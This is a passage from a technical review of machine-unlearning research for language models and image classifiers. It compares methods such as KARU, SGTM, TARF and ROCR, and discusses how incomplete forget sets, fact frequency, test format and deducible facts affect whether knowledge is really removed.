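where $\pi_{ref}$ is here the retrained reference. If the model gives "Carrie" a probability of 0.8 and the reference would give it 0.01, the reward is $-\log 80$, or about −4.4. Since nobody has the reference, KARU keeps only the sign. Tokens that carry the fact get −1, tokens that belong to a refusal get +1, and all others get 0. For retain questions, KARU swaps the signs.

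A second part of the training signal spreads out the model's predictions at the fact-carrying tokens, so that probability doesn't just move from the right answer to a close alternative. Xu, Qu and colleagues justify this by comparing 50 real facts with 50 invented ones. The model's predictions had an average entropy, a measure of spread, of 1.42 for the real facts and 3.96 for the invented ones. KARU also trains more often on retain examples whose hidden states are close to those of the forget set, because unlearning damages those examples most.

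On RWKU, the best version of KARU reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average ROUGE-L score on the forget questions from 76.9 to 22.6. NPO reduced it to 31.5, and RULE, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards whole answers, reduced it to 32.5 using the same learning algorithm as KARU. All three did similar damage to neighboring knowledge, where the score fell from 87.6 to between 71 and 72.

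KARU's advantage over NPO came entirely from direct questions, on which KARU scored 11.2 and NPO 22.9 (lower is better). On adversarial questions, written to get around the unlearning, KARU scored 34.0 and NPO 33.0. If KARU had removed what all expressions of a fact have in common, it should have outperformed NPO on those questions too. Xu, Qu and colleagues also observe that unlearning mainly changes the prediction of the first token of each fact and leaves the later tokens largely unaffected. A user who supplied the beginning of an answer might therefore still get the rest.

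### When labels do not match the concept

Image classifiers make it easier to separate a concept from its examples, because every picture has a label. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 broader categories. The category "people" contains the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In all four of the paper's settings, the forget set contains only pictures of boys and girls, but the labels the model learned and the concept to remove vary.

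| Setting | Labels the model learned | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| All matched | Classes | Boys and girls |
| Target mismatch | Classes | People |
| Model mismatch | Broad categories | Boys and girls |
| Data mismatch | Broad categories | People |

Under target mismatch, the common method of continuing to train on the remaining pictures left accuracy on people at 58.2%. This is about what one would expect if the model forgot only boys and girls, since the other three classes make up 60% of the pictures. Gradient ascent on the boys and girls reduced accuracy on people to 21.4% under target mismatch and 6.0% under data mismatch. A model trained on broad categories represents boys, women and babies similarly, so unlearning some of them affects the rest.

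That similarity becomes a problem under model mismatch. A model retrained without pictures of boys or girls still labels 88.2% of those pictures as people, because it has learned from pictures of men, women and babies. Gradient ascent lowers this figure to 6.8%, so it removes far more than leaving out the data would have.

Zhu, Han and colleagues use the similarity between pictures to find the ones missing from the forget set. Their method, TARF, starts with gradient ascent on the boys and girls and then measures how much the loss on every other training picture has changed:

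$$I(x) = \left|\ell(f_\theta(x), y) - \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x), y)\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $f_\theta$ is the original model, and $f_{\theta_t}$ is the partly unlearned one. Pictures with a large change in loss probably belong to the same concept, so TARF leaves them out and trains normally on the others while gradually reducing the strength of the gradient ascent to zero. Under data mismatch, TARF reduced accuracy on people to zero and left test accuracy at 79.0%, compared with 80.2% for a retrained model.

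### Arranging storage during training

A developer who expects to remove a subject later can try to control where the model stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this during training. The technique blocks or weakens the gradients from chosen data in parts of the network, so that those data change only the parameters set aside for them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in each layer for the unwanted subject and divides the training data into three groups. Text labeled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters. For text labeled as safe, SGTM temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a confident label updates all parameters as usual. After training,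 the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The usual alternative is to filter unwanted text out of the training data, which requires accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. SGTM tolerates missed examples better because the reserved parameters have already learned the subject from the labeled text. Most of the gradient from an unlabeled text on the same subject then goes to those parameters. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the gradients in each part of the model.

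They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish. They then withheld the "unwanted" label from a growing share of the Spanish stories. Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a few Spanish stories got through. Whenever any labels were missing, SGTM produced more forgetting than both filtering and the original gradient routing, although it reduced English performance more than filtering did. Less Spanish also leaked into the other parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the 64-million-parameter model was thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial models.

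A second experiment tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. At any given level of performance on other topics, SGTM left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM needed about 6% more computation to learn the other topics.

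Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to regain its original performance. After SGTM, a model needed 92 million, the same as one trained on strictly filtered data. This is good evidence that SGTM prevents most of the knowledge from remaining elsewhere in the model.

### Hidden or removed

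There is no comparable evidence for ROCR. It changes how early layers represent King's name but leaves the later layers unchanged, and those may still hold facts about him. Ye and colleagues tested it with questions in ordinary language and excluded attackers who can optimize a prompt or change the model's parameters. These tests cannot show whether the model has lost the facts or just no longer connects them to King's name.

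Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no clear benefit from updating only the parameters that store the facts. They first fine-tuned a model on TOFU's retain set. Then they chose a random 10% of the rows in the second feed-forward matrices, which many researchers think store facts, and trained only those rows on the forget set, so they knew which parameters had learned the facts. They then unlearned the facts by updating either those rows or a different random 10%.

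The two choices gave nearly the same results across two models and four unlearning methods. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the rows that had learned the facts and 0.625 for the others. No difference was statistically significant (all p-values above 0.3). Five runs per condition are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

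Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on one particular set of parameters. Unlearning scores were just as good when they left the rows that had learned the facts unchanged and updated the other rows instead. But in that case, the model had probably stopped showing the facts without losing them.

Location can still matter for other kinds of edits. In this experiment, resetting the chosen rows to their earlier values would have restored the retrained reference exactly, but gradient-based unlearning has no access to those values. SGTM does not need them because it trains the rest of the model to work while the reserved parameters are zero.

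Two studies of image classifiers looked for forgotten information in the hidden states. They used a linear probe, a new final layer that researchers train on the hidden states with the original labels while the rest of the network stays fixed. If the probe can identify pictures of a forgotten class, the hidden states still distinguish them from other pictures. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, give a short proof that output tests can miss this. Let $W$ now be a classifier's final layer and $z$ a nonzero vector with $Wz = 0$. Then

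$$W(h + z) = Wh$$

so a network could add $z$ to the hidden state of every forgotten picture, and thereby mark it as forgotten, without changing any output.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested methods for unlearning one class of CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection with ten classes. A method that trains on random labels reduced the model's accuracy on that class to zero, but a probe still reached 92.5% accuracy, close to the 94.0% it reached on the original model. They trace such results to the final layer, which no longer matches that class's hidden states. They propose tying each class's weights in the final layer to the average hidden state of its images, so that unlearning has to change the hidden states too.

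The 92.5% is too high as a measure of how much the model remembered. The probe also reached 77.4% on a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other pictures help the probe recognize that class. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model (85.2%) than on any of the unlearned ones. Their strongest evidence comes from removing 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection, where the probe reached 30.4% on the retrained model and at least 54.7% on every unlearned one.

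Yong and colleagues compared unlearned CIFAR-10 models with ten retrained ones. The probe reached 45.1% on a retrained model, and between 70% and 83% on four unlearned models whose normal accuracy on the class was almost zero. The highest score belonged to POUR-P, a method designed to act on hidden states, so targeting internal representations doesn't guarantee that the information is removed from them. The retrained baseline also differs greatly between the two studies (45% and 77%), so a probe score means little without a retrained model tested in the same way.

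The leftover information sometimes made relearning faster. Given five pictures of the forgotten class, models unlearned with a method called SSD regained 90% accuracy on it in 25 to 35 passes. Retrained models that reached this level took 44 to 48. But models unlearned with Amnesiac, which had a probe score of 74.7%, never regained that accuracy within the limit. So information that a probe can read is not always easy for a model to use again.

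Neither study tested ROCR, KARU or any language model, but they show that output scores alone can't establish that a model has lost the knowledge. Output scores are the main evidence for both ROCR and KARU.

### What data the methods still need

SGTM can work with incomplete labels, but it needs them before training, when the company cannot know that the schoolteacher will write to it. It suits broad subjects that a developer can name in advance. Shilov and colleagues mention a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added parameters after training and still works when people have identified only half of the harmful examples.

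TARF can look for examples missing from a request only if the company still has the training data. Under target mismatch, someone must also specify how many of the remaining classes belong to the concept.

KARU needs both a forget set and a retain set. A program that recognizes names of people, places and organizations picks out most of the fact-carrying tokens from the forget set. It would probably find "Leeds" in the schoolteacher's letter but could miss "car accident" unless somebody added it.

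ROCR comes closest to removing the need for a forget set. The company would need only the schoolteacher's name, a few sentences containing it and a replacement person, so it wouldn't matter which facts she had listed. But all the people in Ye and colleagues' test were famous, and a model may have no distinct representation of a private person whose name appeared in three documents. The edit also takes effect only where the name occurs, so the model could still name her if someone asked about the school's chemistry teachers.

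## What happens when the forget set omits facts or adds facts the model never learned

Redirecting the schoolteacher's name would make her list of facts unnecessary, but most methods train on a list, and hers may omit the car accident, which the model has stored, or include a job the model never learned about. Kim and colleagues, who developed CONFS, measured the effect of each error on invented authors, for whom they could control exactly what the model had learned.

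### The experiment

They used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and TOFU's 200 invented authors, with 20 as targets. For each target, they split 15 question-answer pairs into three groups of five. The first group was stored and requested, meaning the model learned the pairs in fine-tuning and the forget set contains them. The second was stored but omitted from the forget set, and the third was requested but never used to train the model. The retain set is all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors, which the model also learned.

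Kim and colleagues then ran plain gradient ascent on two forget sets. The partial request contains only the 100 requested facts that the model had stored. The padded request contains the same 100 facts plus the 100 that the model had never learned. Neither set includes the 100 omitted facts.

### How one update affects other facts

A step of gradient ascent on one example affects another answer to the extent that their gradients point the same way, and the same rule holds for whole sets of examples. Let $L_D(\theta)$ be the average prediction loss on a set $D$, and $g_D$ its gradient. One small step on a forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$, so the loss on $D$ changes by

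$$L_D(\theta') - L_D(\theta) \approx (\theta' - \theta)\cdot g_D = \eta\; g_F \cdot g_D$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first affects only the requested facts, and the second affects the model's answers about authors in general. Let the gradients be $(3, 1)$ for the requested facts, $(0, 1)$ for the omitted facts and $(0, 1)$ for the retain set, with $\eta = 0.1$. A step on the requested facts raises their own loss by $0.1 \times (9 + 1) = 1$. It raises the loss on both the omitted facts and the retain set by 0.1, so the omitted facts become slightly harder to produce, but only by as much as the retain set does. If the omitted facts also depended on the first parameter, with a gradient of $(2, 1)$, their loss would rise by 0.7.

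To separate real forgetting from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the change on the retain set. Writing $\Delta L$ for the change in loss after a step on the requested facts, they define

$$E_{target} = \Delta L_{requested} - \Delta L_{retain}$$

$$E_{spread} = \Delta L_{omitted} - \Delta L_{retain}$$

A positive $E_{spread}$ means forgetting has also affected other facts about the same author. In the example, $E_{target}$ is 0.9, and $E_{spread}$ is 0.6 if the omitted facts share the first parameter and zero otherwise.

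The approximation holds only for a single small step, so Kim and colleagues recomputed the gradients at every step and also measured the model's performance directly.

### Omitted facts

With the partial request, $E_{target}$ rose sharply during unlearning and $E_{spread}$ stayed close to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length.

| Forget set and step | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Retain set |
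|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Partial request, step 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Partial request, step 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Padded request, step 48 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.435 |
| Padded request, step 60 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

After 60 steps on the partial request, the omitted facts had lost more than a third of their probability because the whole model was getting worse. Facts about authors nobody had asked to remove had lost almost as much, so at most 0.035 of the drop was specific to the target authors. A company that tested only the omitted facts might wrongly conclude that forgetting had begun to spread.

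*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also found that gaps in the forget set weaken forgetting. Ma and colleagues tried to remove everything a fine-tuned Llama-2 model had learned about a TOFU author, using either the 20 original question-answer pairs or 20 that the model had written itself. With NPO and a retain loss, the original pairs reduced the average probability of the author's facts from 0.991 to 0.034, and the self-written pairs only to 0.508. Forget quality was 0.525 with the original pairs and 0.088 with the self-written ones. When Ma and colleagues replaced a growing share of the self-written pairs with original ones, forget quality rose for most of the five methods they tested. The total stayed at 20, so the size of the forget set can't explain the improvement.

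Gradient difference gave a less clear result. It reduced the probability of the author's facts to 0.124 with the original pairs and to 0.114 with the self-written ones, so facts missing from the self-written set evidently faded too. The forgetting may have spread only among facts about that author, or the method may have damaged knowledge of all the invented authors. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations because the retain set consisted of general trivia. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues found that every method harmed knowledge of other invented authors more than knowledge of trivia, which supports the second explanation.

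More recent studies disagree about how complete a forget set must be. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports that unlearning weakens as the forget set covers less of what the model knows about a person, while neighboring knowledge stays fairly stable. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), accuracy on the target fell to zero both with an ordinary forget set and with one that covered almost 90% of the target's facts. Wider coverage mainly helped preserve other knowledge. A forceful enough method can evidently remove facts missing from the forget set, but it then tends to remove other knowledge too.

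Sometimes a person wants the model to forget only what they asked it to forget. *FAME* (2025) gives the example of users who ask a company to remove their contact details or employment history but leave other facts alone. The schoolteacher might want the chatbot to stop mentioning her accident but still tell former pupils where she taught, in which case an $E_{spread}$ of zero would be a success.

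### Never-learned facts

Adding facts that the model never learned improved forgetting only slightly and harmed retention a lot. After 60 steps, the requested facts had a probability of 0.292 with the padded request, slightly lower than with the partial one. But the probability of the retain set had fallen to 0.412, compared with 0.658 with the partial request.

Comparing the two runs at step 60 could be unfair if one had simply forgotten more by then. But at step 48, the padded run had forgotten slightly less than the partial run and had still done more damage to the retain set. The requested facts stood at 0.350 in the padded run and 0.327 in the partial run, while the retain set stood at 0.435 and 0.669 respectively.

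Much of the forgetting in the padded run was probably also general damage to the model. If Kim and colleagues used batches of 16 examples here, as in their main experiments, 60 steps would cover each requested stored fact about ten times with the partial request and about five times with the padded one. The model still forgot the requested facts as much in the padded run, but they ended only 0.120 below the retain set, compared with 0.346 below it in the partial run.

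Gradient size helps explain the harm. When a model gives a token probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$. This is 0.005 for a memorized token with $p = 0.995$, but 0.8, or 160 times as large, for a token in an unfamiliar answer with $p = 0.2$. Unlearning an unfamiliar answer can therefore change the parameters a lot from the first step, while unlearning a well-memorized one changes them very little until its probability starts to fall.

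The gradient's direction matters too. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient of never-learned facts had a much larger inner product with the retain set's gradient than the gradient of stored facts did. They argue that because the model hasn't stored these facts, updates on them mostly change what it uses to answer questions in general. In the two-parameter example, a never-learned fact might have the gradient $(0, 4)$. If such facts make up half the forget set, the average gradient is $(1.5, 2.5)$. One step then raises the loss on the requested facts by 0.7 instead of 1, and the loss on the retain set by 0.25 instead of 0.1.

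The early steps of the experiment fit this account. At step 12, the requested facts still had a probability of 0.983 with the padded request, compared with 0.921 with the partial one. The model had also learned facts about real authors before fine-tuning. Over the same steps, the probability of correct answers about these authors fell from 0.058 to 0.030 with the padded request and rose to 0.077 with the partial one. By step 60, this probability was 0.004 with the padded request.

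The harm is much smaller in the model's generated text. After 60 steps, the ROUGE-L score on the retain set was 0.640 with the partial request and 0.609 with the padded one, and on real authors it was 0.776 and 0.750. A user who only read the chatbot's answers might hardly notice the difference, although the model given the padded request assigns much less probability to correct answers.

### Three forget sets written by the model

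Kim and colleagues applied the same measures to the larger forget sets in their main experiments. They counted a fact as never learned if it did not match any of the original TOFU pairs. The table also gives the cosine between the gradients of the never-learned facts and the retain set, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction. $E_{target}$ is scaled to equal 1 when unlearning the stored facts does not affect the retain set.

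| Forget set | Never-learned share | Cosine with retain set | Rise in retain loss | Scaled $E_{target}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
| RWKU-style prompts | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

The retain loss, which covers a whole answer, was 0.45 before unlearning. A rise of 3.53 so divides the probability of a typical retained answer by about 34, while a rise of 0.11 divides it by about 1.1. Scaled $E_{spread}$ was between −0.01 and 0.03 for all three sets, so the failure to spread was not limited to the small experiment.

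The order matches the gradient analysis's prediction, but this is weak evidence of a general relationship because there are only three forget sets, and they also differ in size and style. The shares of never-learned facts are probably too high, because the strict matching counts a fragment of a stored fact, such as Rajeev Majumdar's link to Dhaka, as never learned.

Full unlearning runs don't follow the same order. After gradient ascent, the average probability on the retain set was 0.527 with free recall and 0.368 with the RWKU-style set, which has a smaller share of never-learned facts but about ten times as many pairs. It was 0.331 with the original TOFU data, which contain no never-learned facts, and 0.621 with CONFS. Never-learned facts are one source of damage, but other sources can matter more in a long run of gradient ascent.

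### Common and rare facts

Even a forget set that contains exactly the stored facts treats them as equally easy to remove. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this on image classifiers, using a measure of how much a model's answer depends on having seen a particular example. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorization score is

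$$m_i = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $f$ is a model trained on all the data and $f_{-i}$ is one trained without that picture. If the score is zero, the original model already treats the picture as a retrained one would, and there is nothing to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues compared forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, middling and high scores. Most methods came closest to the retrained model on the low-scoring pictures, although methods that train on wrong labels showed the opposite trend. Unlearning was also harder when the hidden states of the forget and retain pictures overlapped.

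Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, studied how unlearning a fact depends on how often a language model has seen it. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn questions about either the people shown more often or those shown less often, and tested the result by asking the questions and by having the models complete sentences from the biographies.

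In a model with 20 million parameters, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, but accuracy in completing the biographies remained about 20 points higher for the frequent people. Unlearning had reduced correct answers about both groups to a similar degree, but the models retained more information about the people they had seen often. Larger models, up to 210 million parameters, lost more of the answers and kept more of the biographies. The exception was training the model to refuse, which left biography completion above 98% for both groups.

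Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" appeared together about 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. For the same loss of utility, unlearning affected frequent facts less than infrequent ones. When the model did stop answering questions about frequent facts, it still recognized the right answers in a true-or-false test almost as well as before unlearning.

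In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions ranked by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page. They made the models unlearn either the rarest or the most popular 10% of the facts and measured success by ROUGE-L. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores before and after unlearning.

| Method | Rare facts | Retain set | Popular facts | Retain set |
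|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |

The table only partly supports Borisiuk and colleagues' conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove. Gradient difference removed almost none of the popular facts, but gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of them than of the rare facts. With gradient ascent, each point of forgetting reduced retention about twice as much for popular facts as for rare ones. With NPO, the reduction per point was nearly the same for both. Popular facts were harder to remove from Gemma 7B, where gradient ascent lowered their score only from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score for rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25.

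The benchmark also confounds popularity with how the model learned the facts. Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the questions before unlearning. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.051 on the rarest, so it learned most of the rare ones only during fine-tuning. Krishnan and colleagues' biographies are better evidence that frequency itself matters, because the people in them differed only in how often they appeared.

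Popularity is only one source of variation in how hard facts are to unlearn. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses the parts of the network involved in answering each example to predict how hard that example will be to unlearn. Forget sets it marked as easy gave unlearning scores 2.4 to 3.7 points higher than the usual forget sets. If the schoolteacher's job appears on dozens of web pages and her accident in one old article, the same unlearning may remove the accident but leave the job partly intact.

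### How far the findings carry

Kim and colleagues' controlled experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, released in 2023, and they give no figures for repeated runs. Each target author had only five facts of each kind. They used plain gradient ascent, without a retain loss to limit the damage. A retain loss would probably protect some of the retained facts when the request includes facts the model never learned, but it does not push the model to forget facts the request omits. Rejection tuning might handle a never-learned fact better, since "I do not know the answer" is then the correct response.

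The facts were also all implanted by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that such facts are relatively isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge and may be easier to undo. Ma and colleagues compared unlearning invented authors with unlearning celebrities that Llama-2 had learned about in its original training. When the target was an invented author, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than general knowledge. For celebrities, the damage to knowledge of other celebrities and to general knowledge followed the same trend.

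Kim and colleagues' own figures fit that result. With the partial request, ROUGE-L fell from 0.991 to 0.640 for the retained invented authors, but only from 0.886 to 0.776 for real authors. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a faulty request would damage an ordinary model. It may also understate how far forgetting spreads, because TOFU presents each fact in a separate question. A newspaper profile states several facts about a person together, and a model that learned them that way might lose them together.

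### Why incomplete data sometimes suffice

Omitted facts survived in these experiments. However, Pal and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge just as well with 5% of the usual articles, and RMU worked about as well when Wang and colleagues masked 30% of the words. Repetition could explain the difference. If an omitted example has the same gradient as one in the forget set, a step on the included example raises the loss on both equally, so leaving one out makes no difference. The step doesn't change the loss on the omitted example if the two gradients are orthogonal.

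Pal and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves but did not test it directly. One of their experiments gives it some support. They took a model unlearned on a small subset, with parameters $\theta_s$, and one unlearned on all the articles, with parameters $\theta_a$, and tested the mixtures

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_s + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_a$$

for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed about the same all the way from one model to the other. The missing articles would apparently have moved the parameters to much the same region. This is modest evidence, since short training runs that start from the same model often end in the same region anyway.

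The pattern across datasets also fits this explanation. A few of the biology articles, which share much of their vocabulary, were enough, whereas a tenth of MUSE's more varied news articles was not. In TOFU, the facts about an author mostly don't repeat one another, and the omitted facts survived. But these studies differ in their unlearning methods and tests. RMU disrupts the hidden states of any text on the subject, and a multiple-choice test can't distinguish that from the loss of particular facts. Gradient ascent on short questions is a narrower intervention, which alone might leave omitted facts intact.

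A direct test would keep the model, method and questions the same and change only whether the omitted facts repeat the included ones. Ma and colleagues come closest, because they increased the forget set's coverage while holding its size constant, but they didn't vary repetition. Repetition is therefore the most plausible explanation, but it hasn't been established. If it is right, a letter that includes "I taught chemistry in Leeds" may also weaken the model's memory that the schoolteacher worked at a Leeds school. The letter would have little effect on its memory of the car accident, which has almost nothing in common with the rest of her list.

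## Whether forgetting carries over to other forms of the same knowledge

A fact can survive unlearning even when the schoolteacher's letter includes it and the model has stored it. The company might train the chatbot to forget "I taught chemistry in Leeds" and find that it still picks Leeds from a list of four cities, or names Leeds when someone asks in Turkish or uploads a school photograph.

### One fact in four formats

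Ye and colleagues, who developed ROCR, call this problem form-dependent bias. Their benchmark, ORT, tests knowledge about 200 famous people in four formats. For example, it can test whether a model knows that Stephen King was born in 1947 with a direct question about when he was born, or with a fill-in-the-blank item that leaves a gap after "Stephen King was born in". In a multiple-choice question, the model has to output the letter beside 1947 in a list of years. In a spelled-out question, it has to give the answer one character at a time, as 1, 9, 4 and 7. The multiple-choice questions cover the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank items, and the spelled-out questions the same knowledge as the direct ones.

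The table shows how much four unlearning methods reduced the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage of the original probability. The figures in parentheses are the reductions on facts the model should have kept.

| Method | Direct | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
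| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |

Rejection tuning and DPO train on questions paired with refusals. Their effect shrinks as the test looks less like a question, which Ye and colleagues call cross-task transfer failure. The model learns to answer "When was Stephen King born?" with "I don't know", but a fill-in-the-blank sentence lacks the cue that triggers the refusal. The figures in parentheses suggest that much of this refusal was not specific to King. After rejection tuning, the probability of correct answers to direct questions fell by 58% for the target facts and by 48% for the facts to keep. Format also mattered on general tests, where both methods barely changed scores on two multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which asks direct questions.

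Gradient ascent and NPO train on plain text about each person, so they don't depend on a question. They work about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the model has to output "1947" itself. They do much worse when the answer uses tokens that never appeared as answers in the forget set, which Ye and colleagues call unseen token generalization failure. A model scores each next token $v$ by a dot product $w_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_v$ is that token's vector. Gradient ascent can make "1947" less probable by changing $w_{1947}$, or by moving $h$ away from it in sentences about King. Neither change necessarily lowers the score of the letter "A" after a multiple-choice question, so the model can still use the fact to choose the letter.

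The pattern was less clear on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by only 3%, but that of spelled-out answers by 55%. The larger drop mostly reflects a general decline in the model's ability to spell out answers rather than successful transfer, since the probability of spelled-out answers also fell by 42% for the facts it was meant to keep.

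### Guessing and partial knowledge

A high multiple-choice score after unlearning doesn't prove that the fact survived. Guessing among four options is enough for about 25%. One can allow for this by measuring the fall as a share of the distance above chance,

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0 - 0.25}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities before and after unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's probability from 71.5% to 57.2%, which is 31% of the distance to chance instead of the 20% in the table. For rejection tuning the figure rises from 6% to 9%. Guessing therefore explains part of the gap between multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, but not all of it.

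Partial knowledge could explain more of the 57.2% accuracy that remained after gradient ascent. A model that has lost King's birth year but retains the fact that he published *Carrie* in 1974 can rule out 1870 and 1990. If it eliminates two of four options and picks randomly between the others, it will average 50%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that tests give the model as little new information as possible, but a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer in the prompt.

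The spelled-out questions are better evidence than the multiple-choice ones because they offer no options to guess from or eliminate. Before unlearning, Llama gave correct answers nearly the same probability on direct questions (46.1%) and spelled-out ones (42.5%), but gradient ascent reduced the first by 42% and the second by 15%. ROCR also reduced the first more (71% compared with 29%), even though it doesn't train on answers. To measure how much guessing and elimination contribute to the multiple-choice scores, researchers would have to give the same questions to a model that never learned the facts, which is possible for invented authors but not for Stephen King.

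### Facts that follow from other facts

Sometimes a user can deduce an unlearned fact from other facts the model still supplies. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". If the model still answers that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child.

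They define deep unlearning with a set of stored facts $K$ and a set of rules $R$, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child". Let $\Omega(K, R)$ be everything that follows from the facts by repeated use of the rules, and let $U$ be the facts that unlearning removed. The method has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

so that nobody can deduce $k$ from what remains. There are usually several ways to achieve this. In the example, the model could lose either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father along with the target. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts minimal if removing it blocks every deduction of $k$ and removing only part of it does not. They score a method by how much of the best-matching minimal set $U^*$ it removed:

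$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. If recall is below 1, at least one way to reach the target remains.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then used four methods to unlearn 55 target facts, one at a time. They varied the strength of each method to trace its trade-off between recall and accuracy.

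Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little damage. Deep unlearning did much more damage, since blocking every deduction of one fact can mean removing more than ten others. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy, though gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest. When its recall was at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, meaning that nearly a quarter of the other facts were lost. These were mainly other family relationships, and more than 80% of the biographical facts survived. Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method did better on the two larger models than on the two smaller ones.

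The 0.8 threshold is lenient, because a method can reach it and still leave the target deducible. But family trees are an unusually hard case, because almost every relationship follows from several others, whereas few facts imply that someone had a car accident. The test also checks only whether the target can be deduced from the remaining facts, and a model might fail to combine them without help.

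Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested whether models combine facts, using 250 real people, places, works and other entities. Some questions require two steps, first identifying something related to the entity and then recalling a fact about that related thing. Unlearning with NPO reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.1% to 49.8% on direct questions, from 82.0% to 55.6% on rephrased ones and from 69.7% to 53.1% on two-step ones. Relative to the original scores, accuracy fell by 41% on direct questions but only 24% on two-step ones. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also reports that forgetting generalizes poorly to indirect questions.

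### Other languages

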